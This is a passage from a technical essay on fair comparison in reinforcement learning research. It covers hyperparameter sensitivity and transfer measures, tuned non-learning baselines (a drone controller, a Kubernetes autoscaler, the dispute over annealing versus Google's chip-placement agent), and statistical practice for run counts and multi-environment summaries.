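Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) developed the idea further in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They call an algorithm *complete* if it can run in a new environment without anyone choosing a hyperparameter. Attaching a distribution from which each run draws its hyperparameters makes an existing algorithm complete. They argue that reporting only tuned runs shows "what an algorithm can achieve not what it is likely to achieve".

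They also use a different scale, the *performance percentile*, which is the share of a reference algorithm's runs that score no higher than the run being measured. To combine environments, they use a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the environment and reference algorithm that give it the lowest score. The game's solution supplies the weights, so filling a benchmark with near-copies of the task an algorithm does best on doesn't raise the algorithm's overall score.

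One study ran 11 complete algorithms 10,000 times in each of 15 small environments, drawing their hyperparameters from set distributions. Nearly all of the algorithms did well in their best runs, and they differed mainly in how often they did well and how often they diverged. Versions of Sarsa and Q-learning that adjust their own learning rates scored 0.46 and 0.44. The next algorithm scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05. This is weak evidence about deep PPO, because the algorithms used linear functions instead of neural networks in the larger environments and the researchers had to choose the hyperparameter distributions themselves.

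The approach needs many runs because each result depends on the randomly chosen hyperparameters as well as the seed. Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs per algorithm and environment. In a smaller test with four algorithms, their most cautious confidence intervals could distinguish only a third of the algorithm pairs, even with 10,000 runs. Bootstrap intervals distinguished most pairs with 1,000 runs, but the 95% intervals failed between 6% and 11% of the time instead of 5%. Running this many trials is feasible for small tasks but rarely for deep reinforcement learning.

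Adkins and colleagues rightly object that practitioners don't tune by drawing one setting at random, but the same runs also support less extreme summaries. Kleuker and colleagues plot the share of random settings that reach each score. In the continuous-action tasks, their best variant had the largest share at every score, so its advantage didn't depend on one lucky setting. They add that widening the hyperparameter ranges would lower every method's curve and that moving the centre of the ranges could change how the methods rank.

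### Moving a setting to a new environment

A hyperparameter setting that does well on five tasks may still fail on a sixth. Kleuker and colleagues measure this with a *transfer score*. For each task, they find the setting with the best average on all the other tasks and record how it does on the one left out. They then average the results.

In the example above, tuning P in environment 2 selects setting 3, which scores 0.20 in environment 1. Tuning P in environment 1 selects setting 1, which scores 0.30 in environment 2. P's transfer score is the average of these two scores, 0.25. Q's is 0.65, the average of 0.60 and 0.70.

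The transfer score can never be higher than the average score of the best fixed setting, although Kleuker and colleagues describe transfer as less demanding than using a single setting for all tasks. The setting chosen without using a given task does at least as well on the other tasks as the best fixed setting. If it also did better on the task left out, it would have a higher overall average than the best fixed setting, which is impossible. In their continuous-action tasks, the best SAC variant kept about 75% of its tuned score after transfer, and PPO kept less than half.

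Some evidence suggests that settings transfer at least partly between environments. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* tested whether its defaults, derived from other environments, fell in the region where good values clustered in a new one. They did 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm. A popular library's defaults did only 33% to 63% of the time, no better overall than a random value from the search range.

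### One setting for all environments

Patterson and colleagues built a complete comparison procedure around the fixed setting. Their cross-environment benchmark has four steps:

1. Run every setting in every environment a few times, for example three.
2. Convert each score to the share of all the scores in that environment that are lower.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average across environments.
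4. Run only that setting many more times, for example 100, in each environment, and report those scores.

To test it, they needed to know the right answer. They ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting in six small environments and treated the resulting order as the truth. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers, and counted how many ranked the algorithms wrongly. These are the error rates when each simulated paper tuned separately for each environment:

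| Environment | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

The cross-environment benchmark gave the correct overall order in all 10,000 simulated papers, using three runs per setting for tuning and 250 for the final scores. The procedure took about 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 for per-environment tuning with ten runs per setting.

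The comparison somewhat favors the benchmark. An error in the table is any mistake in the order of four algorithms in one environment, even a swap between two that are almost equal. The benchmark is judged on only one order, for the average of six environments, and its rankings were also less consistent for individual environments. But it does have a statistical advantage, because three runs in each of six environments give 18 scores for each setting.

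The correct order also ranked two simple methods without neural networks above DQN and its close relative DeepQ. DeepQ looked reliable with per-environment tuning, but with one setting for all environments it did worse than random behaviour in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The two simple methods lost more from giving up per-environment tuning, though, which the researchers attribute to these methods having 72 settings to choose from instead of 48. In some simulated papers, an algorithm's score in an environment dropped by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

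Patterson and colleagues also tried choosing the hyperparameter setting on only two of the six environments. With three runs per setting, only about 40% of simulated papers ranked the methods correctly. The two simple methods remained indistinguishable even with 100 runs and four environments, so leaving out environments brought no savings.

In a larger demonstration, the researchers compared two kinds of random exploration for DDPG on 28 simulated control tasks. Earlier papers had disagreed about whether noise that drifts gradually works better than noise drawn independently at each step. They tuned each version by trying 36 settings with three runs each, then did 30 runs of the chosen setting, and found no meaningful difference. Tuning chose the same setting for both versions, so the tie does not depend on a luckier search for one of them. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark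 can still be gamed, because a laboratory that repeats the procedure while improving its own method gains an advantage over its baselines.

A variant of the benchmark chooses the setting with the highest minimum score across environments. For P that is setting 2, with a minimum of 0.60, and for Q it is setting 1, with 0.70. In simulation, conclusions based on this variant varied somewhat less than those based on averages. The variant also emphasizes failures. For many settings, DQN scored lowest on Cartpole, so an improvement there would raise its score a lot, but a small improvement on Acrobot would not change it.

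### Which hyperparameters to retune

The measures so far describe a whole method, but a practitioner who moves a method to a new task also wants to know which hyperparameter values to keep. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) give each hyperparameter a consistency score. They rank its values in each environment, with ties for values whose performance overlaps within one standard deviation. For each value, they take the difference between its highest and lowest rank across environments and divide by the number of values minus one. They then average the results over all values. A score of 0 means the ranking never changes, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning.

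P's three settings, treated as three learning rates, rank 1, 2, 3 in environment 1 and 3, 2, 1 in environment 2. The rank differences are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing them by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1, which average to a score of 0.67. Q's settings also reverse their order, so Q scores 0.67 if its performance is measured precisely. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, all of Q's settings tie and its score drops to 0, while P's stays at 0.67. The score therefore depends on noise, and when measurements are precise it can be high for a hyperparameter that hardly matters.

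Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 hyperparameters of two DQN-based agents on 26 Atari games, with about 108,000 runs in total. Good values for one agent were mostly good for the other, which is unsurprising because the agents are closely related. Values that were good after 100,000 steps were mostly not good after 40 million frames (about 10 million steps). The least consistent hyperparameters were Adam's epsilon and how often the agent updates its network. Values transferred worst between games, and the best batch size for one game could be the worst for another.

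A study of two similar agents on 26 games concludes that no single hyperparameter setting can perform strongly in every environment. That evidence is too narrow to establish the claim, and DreamerV3's results on 150 tasks suggest that some algorithms come much closer than others to having such a setting. But the finding is a good reason to retune a DQN-type agent for each new game.

The JumpStart study measured the share of a method's sensitivity that comes from each hyperparameter. Within each dataset, the researchers took the absolute rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score, then divided it by the sum of these values for all of the method's hyperparameters. One to three hyperparameters usually dominated, but they often differed between datasets. On Atari, learning rate had the largest share for every algorithm. On robots and mazes, the largest share belonged to the discount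 factor for BCQ, the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer (which predicts actions from a target return), and the strength of the penalty on the policy for ReBRAC. For ACT, it was the learning rate overall, but on several datasets the number of steps it predicts at once mattered more.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters tuned | Share of the top three | Share if all were equal | Rough share if none mattered |
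|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | 12 | 74.5% | 25% | 49% |
| ReBRAC | 9 | 85.8% | 33.3% | 59% |
| ACT | 6 | 88.7% | 50% | 75% |

The study compares the top three hyperparameters' share with an equal split, which exaggerates the concentration because the researchers pick the top three after seeing the correlations, and some correlations will be larger than others by chance. The last column estimates the top-three share if every hyperparameter were irrelevant and the correlations were only noise. The observed shares are still higher than these estimates, so the concentration is real but smaller than the comparison with an equal split suggests.

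A more serious weakness is that rank correlation can miss a hyperparameter whose scores peak in the middle of its range, because it detects scores that mostly rise or mostly fall as the value increases. If five increasing learning rates score 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, the correlation is zero, although the choice makes a fivefold difference. When the researchers removed the 10% and then the 25% of runs nearest the ends of the ranges, the top-ranked hyperparameter stayed the same for every algorithm. This makes it unlikely that extreme values produced the ranking, but the correlation could still miss peaks in the middle of a range.

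*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of agents that learn from fixed data to reach chosen goals, fits a straight line to the score against the logarithm of each hyperparameter and reports the share of variance that the line explains. A straight line fits poorly when the score rises and then falls, so the researchers also fit a random forest, which can follow curves. Within the ranges they tried, the learning rate mattered more than a hyperparameter that controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. They note that the two ranges differed, so the comparison holds only for their search.

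### Matching the measure to the decision

P is the better method for some users and Q for others:

| Situation | Suitable measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can tune thoroughly in each environment | Average of the best score in each environment | 0.925 | 0.73 |
| The user needs one setting for a known group of environments | Best fixed average | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| The same, but a failure in any environment is costly | Highest worst-environment score | 0.60 | 0.70 |
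| The user will move to a new environment without tuning there | Transfer score | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| The user will take one plausible setting and run it | Average over random settings | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Sensitivity is most useful for deciding whether tuning is worth the compute. Tuning per environment gains 0.275 for P and 0.03 for Q, so a laboratory that has already chosen Q can use its compute for something else. Effective dimensionality and the consistency score help with planning a search by showing how many hyperparameters it must include and which ones. Rank-correlation shares take little compute and give a first look at a completed search.

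*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* argues that sensitivity varies so much between environments that researchers should avoid aggregate results. That is too strict for someone who needs one setting for a known group of tasks. Researchers can easily address the objection by publishing the average score of every setting in every environment, so that readers can calculate whichever of these measures they need.

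The lowest score over a grid is a poor measure of sensitivity because it mostly reflects how far the grid extends. In the PPO experiment, the policy's learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1 and the entropy coefficient from 0.001 to 10. Training diverged at some settings near these extremes, so the lowest score over such a grid comes from an agent that learned nothing, whichever variant it used.

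The minimum also keeps falling as the search adds settings, so testing a method more thoroughly makes it look more fragile. The 10th percentile of randomly drawn settings is a better choice for a cautious user. It still depends on the range they are drawn from, but it stabilizes as the number of settings grows, and one unlucky run hardly affects it.

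## Baselines that do not learn: controllers, heuristics and search

Some of the strongest baselines for deep reinforcement learning need no training. A short rule can set the number of servers for a website, a control law derived from physics can fly a drone, and a search program can lay out a chip by trying a huge number of arrangements. These baselines usually have only a few hyperparameters, and testing one setting of a simple rule can take seconds, whereas each new setting of a learner requires a training run. Researchers can therefore test most of a rule's possible settings, which makes it easier to find its true best setting for a worst-versus-best comparison.

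These methods also differ in their built-in knowledge and in when they use computation. A rule may contain facts that a learner has to discover by trial and error, such as how a drone's tilt changes its path. A learner does most of its training once, and afterwards each decision takes a single pass through a network. A search program needs no training but starts afresh on every new problem.

### A drone with an arm

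In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a geometric controller on a simulated four-rotor drone. The end of an arm fixed to the drone had to follow a moving target. The controller uses the drone's equations of motion to turn errors in position and tilt into thrust and turning force. Its 12 hyperparameters are *gains*, which set how strongly it reacts to each error. The researchers reduced them to 8 by using the same gains for both horizontal axes.

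Four earlier papers compared a learned controller with a geometric one. All four trained the learned controller on an explicit objective but did not tune the geometric controller's gains for it. Three trained the learned controller only on hovering, which is easier than following a path. The fourth trained it on moving paths and gave it the upcoming path, while the geometric controller received only part of that information.

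Kunapuli and colleagues gave PPO and a geometric controller the same reward function, the same kinds of path and the same information about the path ahead. They used a model-based search to tune the controller's gains for each task, because PPO also trained separately for each one. They also improved PPO by tightening the position tolerance in its reward from 0.8 to 0.1 during training. The gap was much smaller than earlier papers had reported. The geometric controller followed slow paths more accurately, while PPO recovered faster from disturbances and did better on tasks that required agility.

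### Six learners and a cloud autoscaler

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated cloud service that runs as several identical copies, called replicas. Running more replicas costs more, but running too few makes the service slow. A *violation* occurs when the slowest 5% of requests take longer than 500 milliseconds or more than 5% of requests fail.

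The baseline is the rule in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services. Every 15 seconds, which is also the default interval in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it computes

new replicas = current replicas × CPU use / 70,

rounds up, and keeps the result between 1 and 10. The 70 is the target CPU use in per cent.

The learners were PPO, DQN, SAC, TD3, DDPG and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. They saw six measurements, including CPU use and request rate, and could add or remove up to two replicas at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds for 50,000 steps on one traffic pattern, then tested it for a simulated hour on six patterns. The paper's "240 runs" are these tests, and the learners' share of them comes from 30 trained agents. Here are the average results on three patterns:

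| Method | Steady: cost ($) | Steady: violations | Bursty: cost ($) | Bursty: violations | Sudden spike: cost ($) | Sudden spike: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.0022 | 0.0 | 0.0025 | 30.0 | 0.0021 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 0.0031 | 0.0 | 0.0031 | 13.7 | 0.0030 | 19.1 |
| DQN | 0.0031 | 0.1 | 0.0029 | 17.4 | 0.0031 | 32.5 |
| A2C | 0.0032 | 0.0 | 0.0038 | 12.4 | 0.0036 | 23.3 |
| SAC | 0.0036 | 0.0 | 0.0037 | 8.1 | 0.0039 | 18.9 |
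| DDPG | 0.0011 | 0.9 | 0.0011 | 125.0 | 0.0011 | 300.0 |

The paper claims that a properly calibrated rule beats all six algorithms on cost on every traffic pattern, but DDPG was cheaper than the rule on every one. The researchers excluded DDPG from the ranking because it had learned to run a single replica whatever the traffic, a policy that fails badly when traffic rises. Excluding it is reasonable for a service with changing traffic, but on steady traffic the same policy halved the cost with 0.9 violations.

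The word "calibrated" also overstates how much the baseline was tuned. Zhang and colleagues describe their 70% target as the default production setting and report no search over other values, although they name the target and the cool-down window as hyperparameters that strongly affect performance. Red Hat's *HorizontalPodAutoscaler* reference lists a default of 80% when a user specifies nothing. An older documentation page, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaler*, describes a window, five minutes by default, that delays the removal of replicas after a spike. The study's formula has no such window.

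The simulator's equations show how much the target can matter. CPU use is 5 + 0.7 × (requests per minute per replica), so at 100 requests a minute a single replica runs at 75%. With a 70% target, the rule adds a second replica and keeps it. With an 85% target, it would usually stay at one and cost about the same as DDPG, presumably with similar violations. The equations also favour the rule because they make CPU use almost exactly proportional to the load on each replica, as the rule assumes.

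The learners had little tuning either and mostly ran at a software library's default settings. Two of the six apparently learned only to hold a constant number of replicas. TD3's averages on every pattern match what five agents would produce if three stayed at one replica and two stayed at ten. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that 50,000 steps may be too few for some of the algorithms.

Cost was also a minor part of the learners' training objective. Their reward subtracts 0.01 per replica per step and 1 per violation, so avoiding one violation offsets the penalty for running one replica for 100 steps, or 25 minutes. An agent trained on this reward should add replicas to avoid violations, and ranking it on cost alone penalises it for doing so.

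On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule and cost 24% more. The cost figures imply that PPO used about 0.55 extra replicas for an hour, or 33 replica-minutes, to avoid 16.3 violations. PPO is therefore the better choice if avoiding a violation is worth more than about two replica-minutes, and the training reward set that value at 25.

The rule's best results are stronger than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the rule trails the best learners on bursty and spike traffic, but on the spike it had fewer violations than any learner and cost less than all except DDPG. On steady cycles and a gradual rise, neither the rule nor PPO had any violations, and the rule cost less. These wins are good evidence for the rule, since tuning could only have improved it, but they reveal little about what tuned learners could do.

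The rule's results have no spread across its five runs, so it probably faced identical traffic each time. If so, the bursty comparison rests on one sequence of bursts, and the error bars show only how much the trained agents differ. The paper defines the violation count as the number of steps with a violation, but the reported counts cannot be that, because they reach 989 in a test of 240 steps. The dollar figures don't match the stated price per replica, although the ratios between them are consistent with the reported numbers of replicas.

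### Comparing curves instead of points

When a task has two goals, such as low cost and few violations, testing each method at a single setting may show that one has lower cost and the other has fewer violations, so neither is better on both goals. Each method can usually trade one goal for the other, so it is more useful to compare their full trade-off curves.

For the rule, a researcher could try eight targets from 30% to 95% with five window lengths, and run each of the 40 settings on five traffic sequences. This takes 48,000 simulated steps (40 × 5 × 240), fewer than one training run of a learner. To get the learner's curve, the researcher would retrain it with different penalties per violation, for example 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. With five seeds per penalty, that takes 1.25 million steps per algorithm, not counting any tuning of the learning rate.

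The researcher then plots every setting's average cost against its average violations and drops any setting that another beats on both. In the bursty results above, this removes A2C, because SAC was cheaper and had fewer violations. An operator can alternate between two settings, so any average on the straight line between two neighbouring points is achievable. The method whose curve is lower at a given cost is better for a user with that budget. The curves may cross, so the better method can depend on the budget.

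This could settle whether PPO has an advantage over the rule on bursty traffic. The advantage disappears if some setting of the rule costs $0.0031 with 10 violations, but remains if the best setting at that cost has 20. The published data are not enough to determine which is true.

Both methods should be tuned on the same traffic. Zhang and colleagues argue that the rule cannot overfit because it does not train on any traffic pattern. This holds if the rule's target is fixed, but a target tuned on one pattern can work badly on another. A fair comparison would tune the rule on the pattern the learners trained on, then test both methods on new sequences of all six patterns.

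### Google's chip-placement agent

A chip contains large ready-made blocks called *macros*, many of them memory, and up to millions of small logic cells. The positions of the macros affect the chip's wire length, speed and power use. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained an agent at Google to place macros one at a time. Its reward is the negative of a *proxy cost*, a weighted sum of estimated wire length, density and congestion. They reported that the agent produced layouts as good as or better than those of human designers in under six hours.

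*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a preprint, describes three baselines. The first was a set of human layouts, on which a production team had spent several weeks with feedback from a commercial tool. The second was RePlAce, an academic program that optimised a different objective from the agent's. The third was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help, and accepts harmful ones less often as it runs. It optimised the same cost as the agent, so it is the most direct comparison.

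Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the reinforcement learning agent on public designs. The first version appeared in 2023, and a journal accepted a much extended one in December 2025. In the first version, annealing used 320 parallel workers for 12.5 hours. According to Cheng and colleagues, the 2021 paper had used a similar amount of computation for annealing, so its annealer was not short of computation. They improved the annealing algorithm by adding two kinds of move and two sensible starting layouts, and concluded that annealing and human experts did better than the agent.

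Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that this test had severely weakened the agent. It had no *pre-training*, or practice on other chip blocks, which they call the key advantage of their method. Without pre-training, the agent needed 48 hours on one public design to approach what the pre-trained version reached in 6. The test also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. Training stopped before the agent had converged, and the designs used older manufacturing technology.

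Goldie and colleagues also report a blind test on 20 blocks of Google's AI chips. Engineers preferred the agent's layouts to one commercial program's by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and to another's by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google has used the agent's layouts in several generations of chips, and Goldie and colleagues argue that it would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. This is good evidence that the agent is useful, but it doesn't show how a strong annealer would have done on the same blocks. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the designs are secret.

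In September 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of a pre-trained agent. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reported that this had reignited the criticism. The release allowed Cheng and colleagues to test the agent. They raised the number of collecting processes to 256, doubled the length of training and added designs in a more recent technology. They kept 8 GPUs, citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommended this setup. On a public Google design, their trained agents scored better than Google's published reference, which suggests that they ran the method correctly.

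They also rebuilt the annealer. It now uses 80 workers, and nine times during a run it copies the best 8 layouts over the rest. These are the results for one large design in an older technology:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Total signal delay beyond the limit (ns) | Hours | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 | 56.8 | 19,068 |
| Agent, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 64.0 | 21,507 |
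| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 11.2 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | under 12 | – |

Lower is better in every column, and the CPU-hours count one GPU as ten CPUs. Pre-training helped, but annealing reached a lower proxy cost with about 4% of the computation. The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the least delay, so proxy cost is a poor predictor of the finished chip's performance. In a separate check of 30 layouts, the rank correlation between proxy cost and total delay was only 0.09.

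Across three designs in three technologies, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases and shorter wires than the pre-trained agent in seven, but the agent had less total delay in six. The agent won on proxy cost in three cases, all on the design with the most logic cells. On that design, the researchers had cut annealing to a quarter of the iterations it got on the smallest design to keep every run under 12 hours, while the agent trained for about 90 hours or more. Running annealing for a similar time would show whether learning scales better.

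Most of these figures come from single runs. On one design, Cheng and colleagues trained the agent from scratch nine times and ran annealing ten times. The average proxy cost was 0.926 for annealing and 0.949 for the agent, each with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the difference is clear. The team did not repeat the runs of the pre-trained agent.

Both sides agree that the 2023 test did not pre-train the agent and used fewer processes and GPUs. They disagree about why it skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues say the public code always supported it, while Cheng and colleagues say the code came without the necessary scripts. The two sides also disagree about whether more processes improve the final layout or only speed up training. Cheng and colleagues cite the 2022 Google paper as evidence that they only speed up training.

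Critics can undertune a learner. An unpublished 2022 study inside Google also reported that better annealing beat the agent. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found the study's conclusions unsupported, and that one-line scripts improved the agent's results so much that it beat the study's annealer.

The extended assessment came out after Google's 2024 reply and addresses most of Google's complaints. Its main comparison still leaves out a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the small cells, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to test the method as published in 2021. They report a separate experiment with the newer program outside the journal paper. On public designs, the evidence favours annealing on proxy cost and computation, and the commercial program on wire length.

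### How to tune a baseline that does not learn

1. Choose a strong baseline. Ask people who do the task for a living what they use, and check that the software version is current. Add trivial baselines too, such as a constant action. A single fixed replica would have matched DDPG exactly.
2. List its hyperparameters, including those that people usually leave alone. For a rule, these may be targets, gains and waiting times. For a search program, they include the types of move, the starting point and the number of parallel workers.
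3. Give it the learner's objective, and write down what each side can observe, what it can practise on and what its designer built in. If one side has extra information, such as the path ahead, either give it to both or run the comparison with and without it. Knowledge built into a rule is legitimate if a real user would have it too.
4. Search widely on the tuning data. For a cheap rule, a few hundred settings are usually affordable. Give the learner a serious search as well.
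5. Test the chosen settings on new data, with several seeds for any method that uses chance. If there are two goals, compare curves. For a search program, plot the best score against running time, so that readers can see whether it was still improving when it stopped.
6. Add up the cost of each method, including engineers' hours, tuning, training and use. Report the hours separately, because their price varies from one user to another.

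Whether a learner costs less overall than a search program depends on how many problems it is used to solve. Suppose tuning and training cost *F*, and each new problem costs *r* with the learner and *s* with the search program. If *r* is less than *s*, the learner becomes cheaper overall after *F*/(*s* − *r*) problems. For example, if tuning and training cost $2,000 and each problem costs $1 with the learner and $21 with the search program, the learner breaks even after 100 problems.

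The chip agent does not meet the condition on the design in the table. It trains further on each new design, which in this case took 64 hours and cost about $2,100 at the cloud price of $33.06 an hour that Cheng and colleagues quote. Annealing took 11.2 hours and cost about $36 at their price of $3.21 an hour. Even the six hours of training reported in 2021 would cost about $200 at the agent's hourly price. The agent therefore cannot recover the cost of its pre-training through cheaper computation, and its layouts would have to be good enough to justify the extra cost.

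## Writing up a comparison, and judging someone else's

A reader needs to know how much a result depends on chance and on the choice of hyperparameters and environments. Extra runs are the easiest part to plan, but they reduce only the uncertainty due to chance.

### How many runs

A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real difference. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and a *power analysis* estimates how many runs are needed to get enough power. As an example, Colas and colleagues compare two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. Five runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's t-test gave p = 0.1, so the gap of 1,382 was not significant.

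Colas and colleagues then asked how often a test would miss a true gap of that size. With five runs each, the standard error of the gap is √(1,341²/5 + 990²/5), or about 745, so a true gap of 1,382 is about 1.9 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of about 1.9 standard errors for significance, so it would miss the true gap 51% of the time. With ten runs each, the chance of missing it falls to 19%. They ran each algorithm ten times and found a significant difference.

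Most papers use a two-sided test, which is harder to pass. It would miss this gap roughly two thirds of the time with five runs and 30% with ten. Getting the miss rate below 20% would take about 13 runs.

The answer depends on the gap divided by the standard deviation of a single run. This table gives the runs per method for an 80% chance of detection with a two-sided test, if both methods are equally noisy:

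| True gap, in standard deviations | On the walker, if the standard deviation is 500 | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 points | 6 |
| 1 | 500 points | 17 |
| 0.5 | 250 points | 64 |
| 0.25 | 125 points | 253 |

The researcher should decide beforehand what gap would matter to a user. Without a basis for choosing one, 30 runs of each reported setting is a reasonable default, because that is usually enough to detect a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation.

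The weak point of a power analysis is the estimate of the standard deviation, which a small pilot tends to put too low. Colas and colleagues give an example that needs 17 runs, but where a pilot that underestimates the standard deviation by 40% leads to a plan for 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs per method, and more final runs than the calculation gives. Such a pilot can take as much compute as the experiment. If the hyperparameter search ran several seeds per setting, the spread among seeds of the good settings gives a usable estimate without a separate pilot.

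Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how much extra training runs narrow the confidence interval around an average score. Their benchmark has eight simulated robot tasks in which an agent must earn reward while keeping a cost, such as the cost of hitting obstacles, under a limit. They trained each of eight algorithms 20 times on each task. Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the average score with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five.

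Much of that fall comes from the formula for the interval, the average plus or minus *t* · *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of runs. The multiplier *t* is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. Tomilin and colleagues consider the gains after five runs small, although they used ten in their main experiments. But an interval of ±22% is too wide to distinguish methods that differ by 10%, and going from five runs to ten normally narrows it by about 40%.

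Three of the tasks still had intervals of around 30% at ten runs, while two had intervals of about 5%. Agents on the hardest tasks occasionally learn nothing useful, and a small sample may not include any of these failures. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar results.

Patterson and colleagues found the same problem with DQN on Puddle World, where about 5% of runs score very badly. Ten runs contain no such failure about 60% of the time, which makes the average look too high and too certain. The researchers got accurate bootstrap intervals with about 20 runs and an accurate average with 30. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

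Extra test episodes do not replace extra training runs. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms with ten seeds on each of five Atari games and tested every agent for 100 episodes. On *Breakout*, they report an average PPO score of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, which appears to treat all 1,000 episodes as independent. That standard error is far too small for a claim about PPO, because there were only ten training runs. The extra episodes are still useful, because they take little compute and show how one agent's scores vary. On *Q\*bert*, A2C's scores formed two clusters, and scores near its average of 2,425 were among the least common.

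Pairing the two methods' runs can reduce the number needed. Patterson and colleagues suggest separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that both methods can face the same starting positions. The researcher then analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of runs needed. The saving will be smaller when the two agents' experiences soon diverge, as they often do in long training runs.

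### Summarising many environments

A benchmark with dozens of environments needs a summary. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed a set of statistics that many researchers now use. Suppose a method has four runs in each of two environments, with these normalised scores:

- Environment 1: 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1
- Environment 2: 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 2.5

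| Statistic | What it is | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all eight scores | 0.875 |
| Interquartile mean | Average of the middle half: 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Optimality gap | Average shortfall below a target of 1, ignoring anything above it | 0.325 |
| Performance profile | Share of runs that score above each threshold | 75% above 0.45, 25% above 1 |

The score of 2.5 raises the mean but has no effect on the interquartile mean. The optimality gap ignores how far a run exceeds the target, so a huge score in one game cannot make up for failures in other games. A performance profile is a curve, and if one method's curve lies above another's at every threshold, the first method is also ahead on all the other statistics.

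To get a *stratified bootstrap interval*, the researcher draws four scores with replacement from environment 1 and four from environment 2, then recalculates the statistic. One draw might be 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 from the first and 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 2.5 from the second, giving an interquartile mean of 0.625. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing separately from each environment keeps the mix of environments the same, so the interval shows how much the result might change with new seeds in those environments, but not what would happen in other environments.

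Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only 100,000 steps per game, a little under two hours of play. Papers had usually reported the median score across games, based on three to five runs. With 26 games, the median is the average of the two middle scores, so a large change in any other game may have no effect on it. They ran each algorithm 100 times per game, then drew smaller samples to see how much the results of a typical paper would vary. They found that a reliable median requires 50 to 100 runs.

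They also found that two newer methods, CURL and SUNRISE, owed much of their reported lead to a change in scoring. Their scores were the maximum over several evaluations, while the score for the retuned Rainbow that had overtaken SimPLe came from the end of training. This is selection bias again, but among evaluations instead of hyperparameter settings.

The interquartile mean can hide failed runs. If a method scores 1 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the other 20%, its interquartile mean is 1, while its mean is 0.8 and its optimality gap is 0.2. A paper that uses the interquartile mean should therefore also report the optimality gap or the share of failed runs. Patterson and colleagues saw occasional disastrous runs from DQN in nearly every environment they tested, and object to a statistic that drops them. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across a collection of environments,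 where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate.

### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval over seeds comes from runs of one hyperparameter setting, so it does not measure performance under any other. Agarwal and colleagues state in an appendix that their tools assess performance after tuning.

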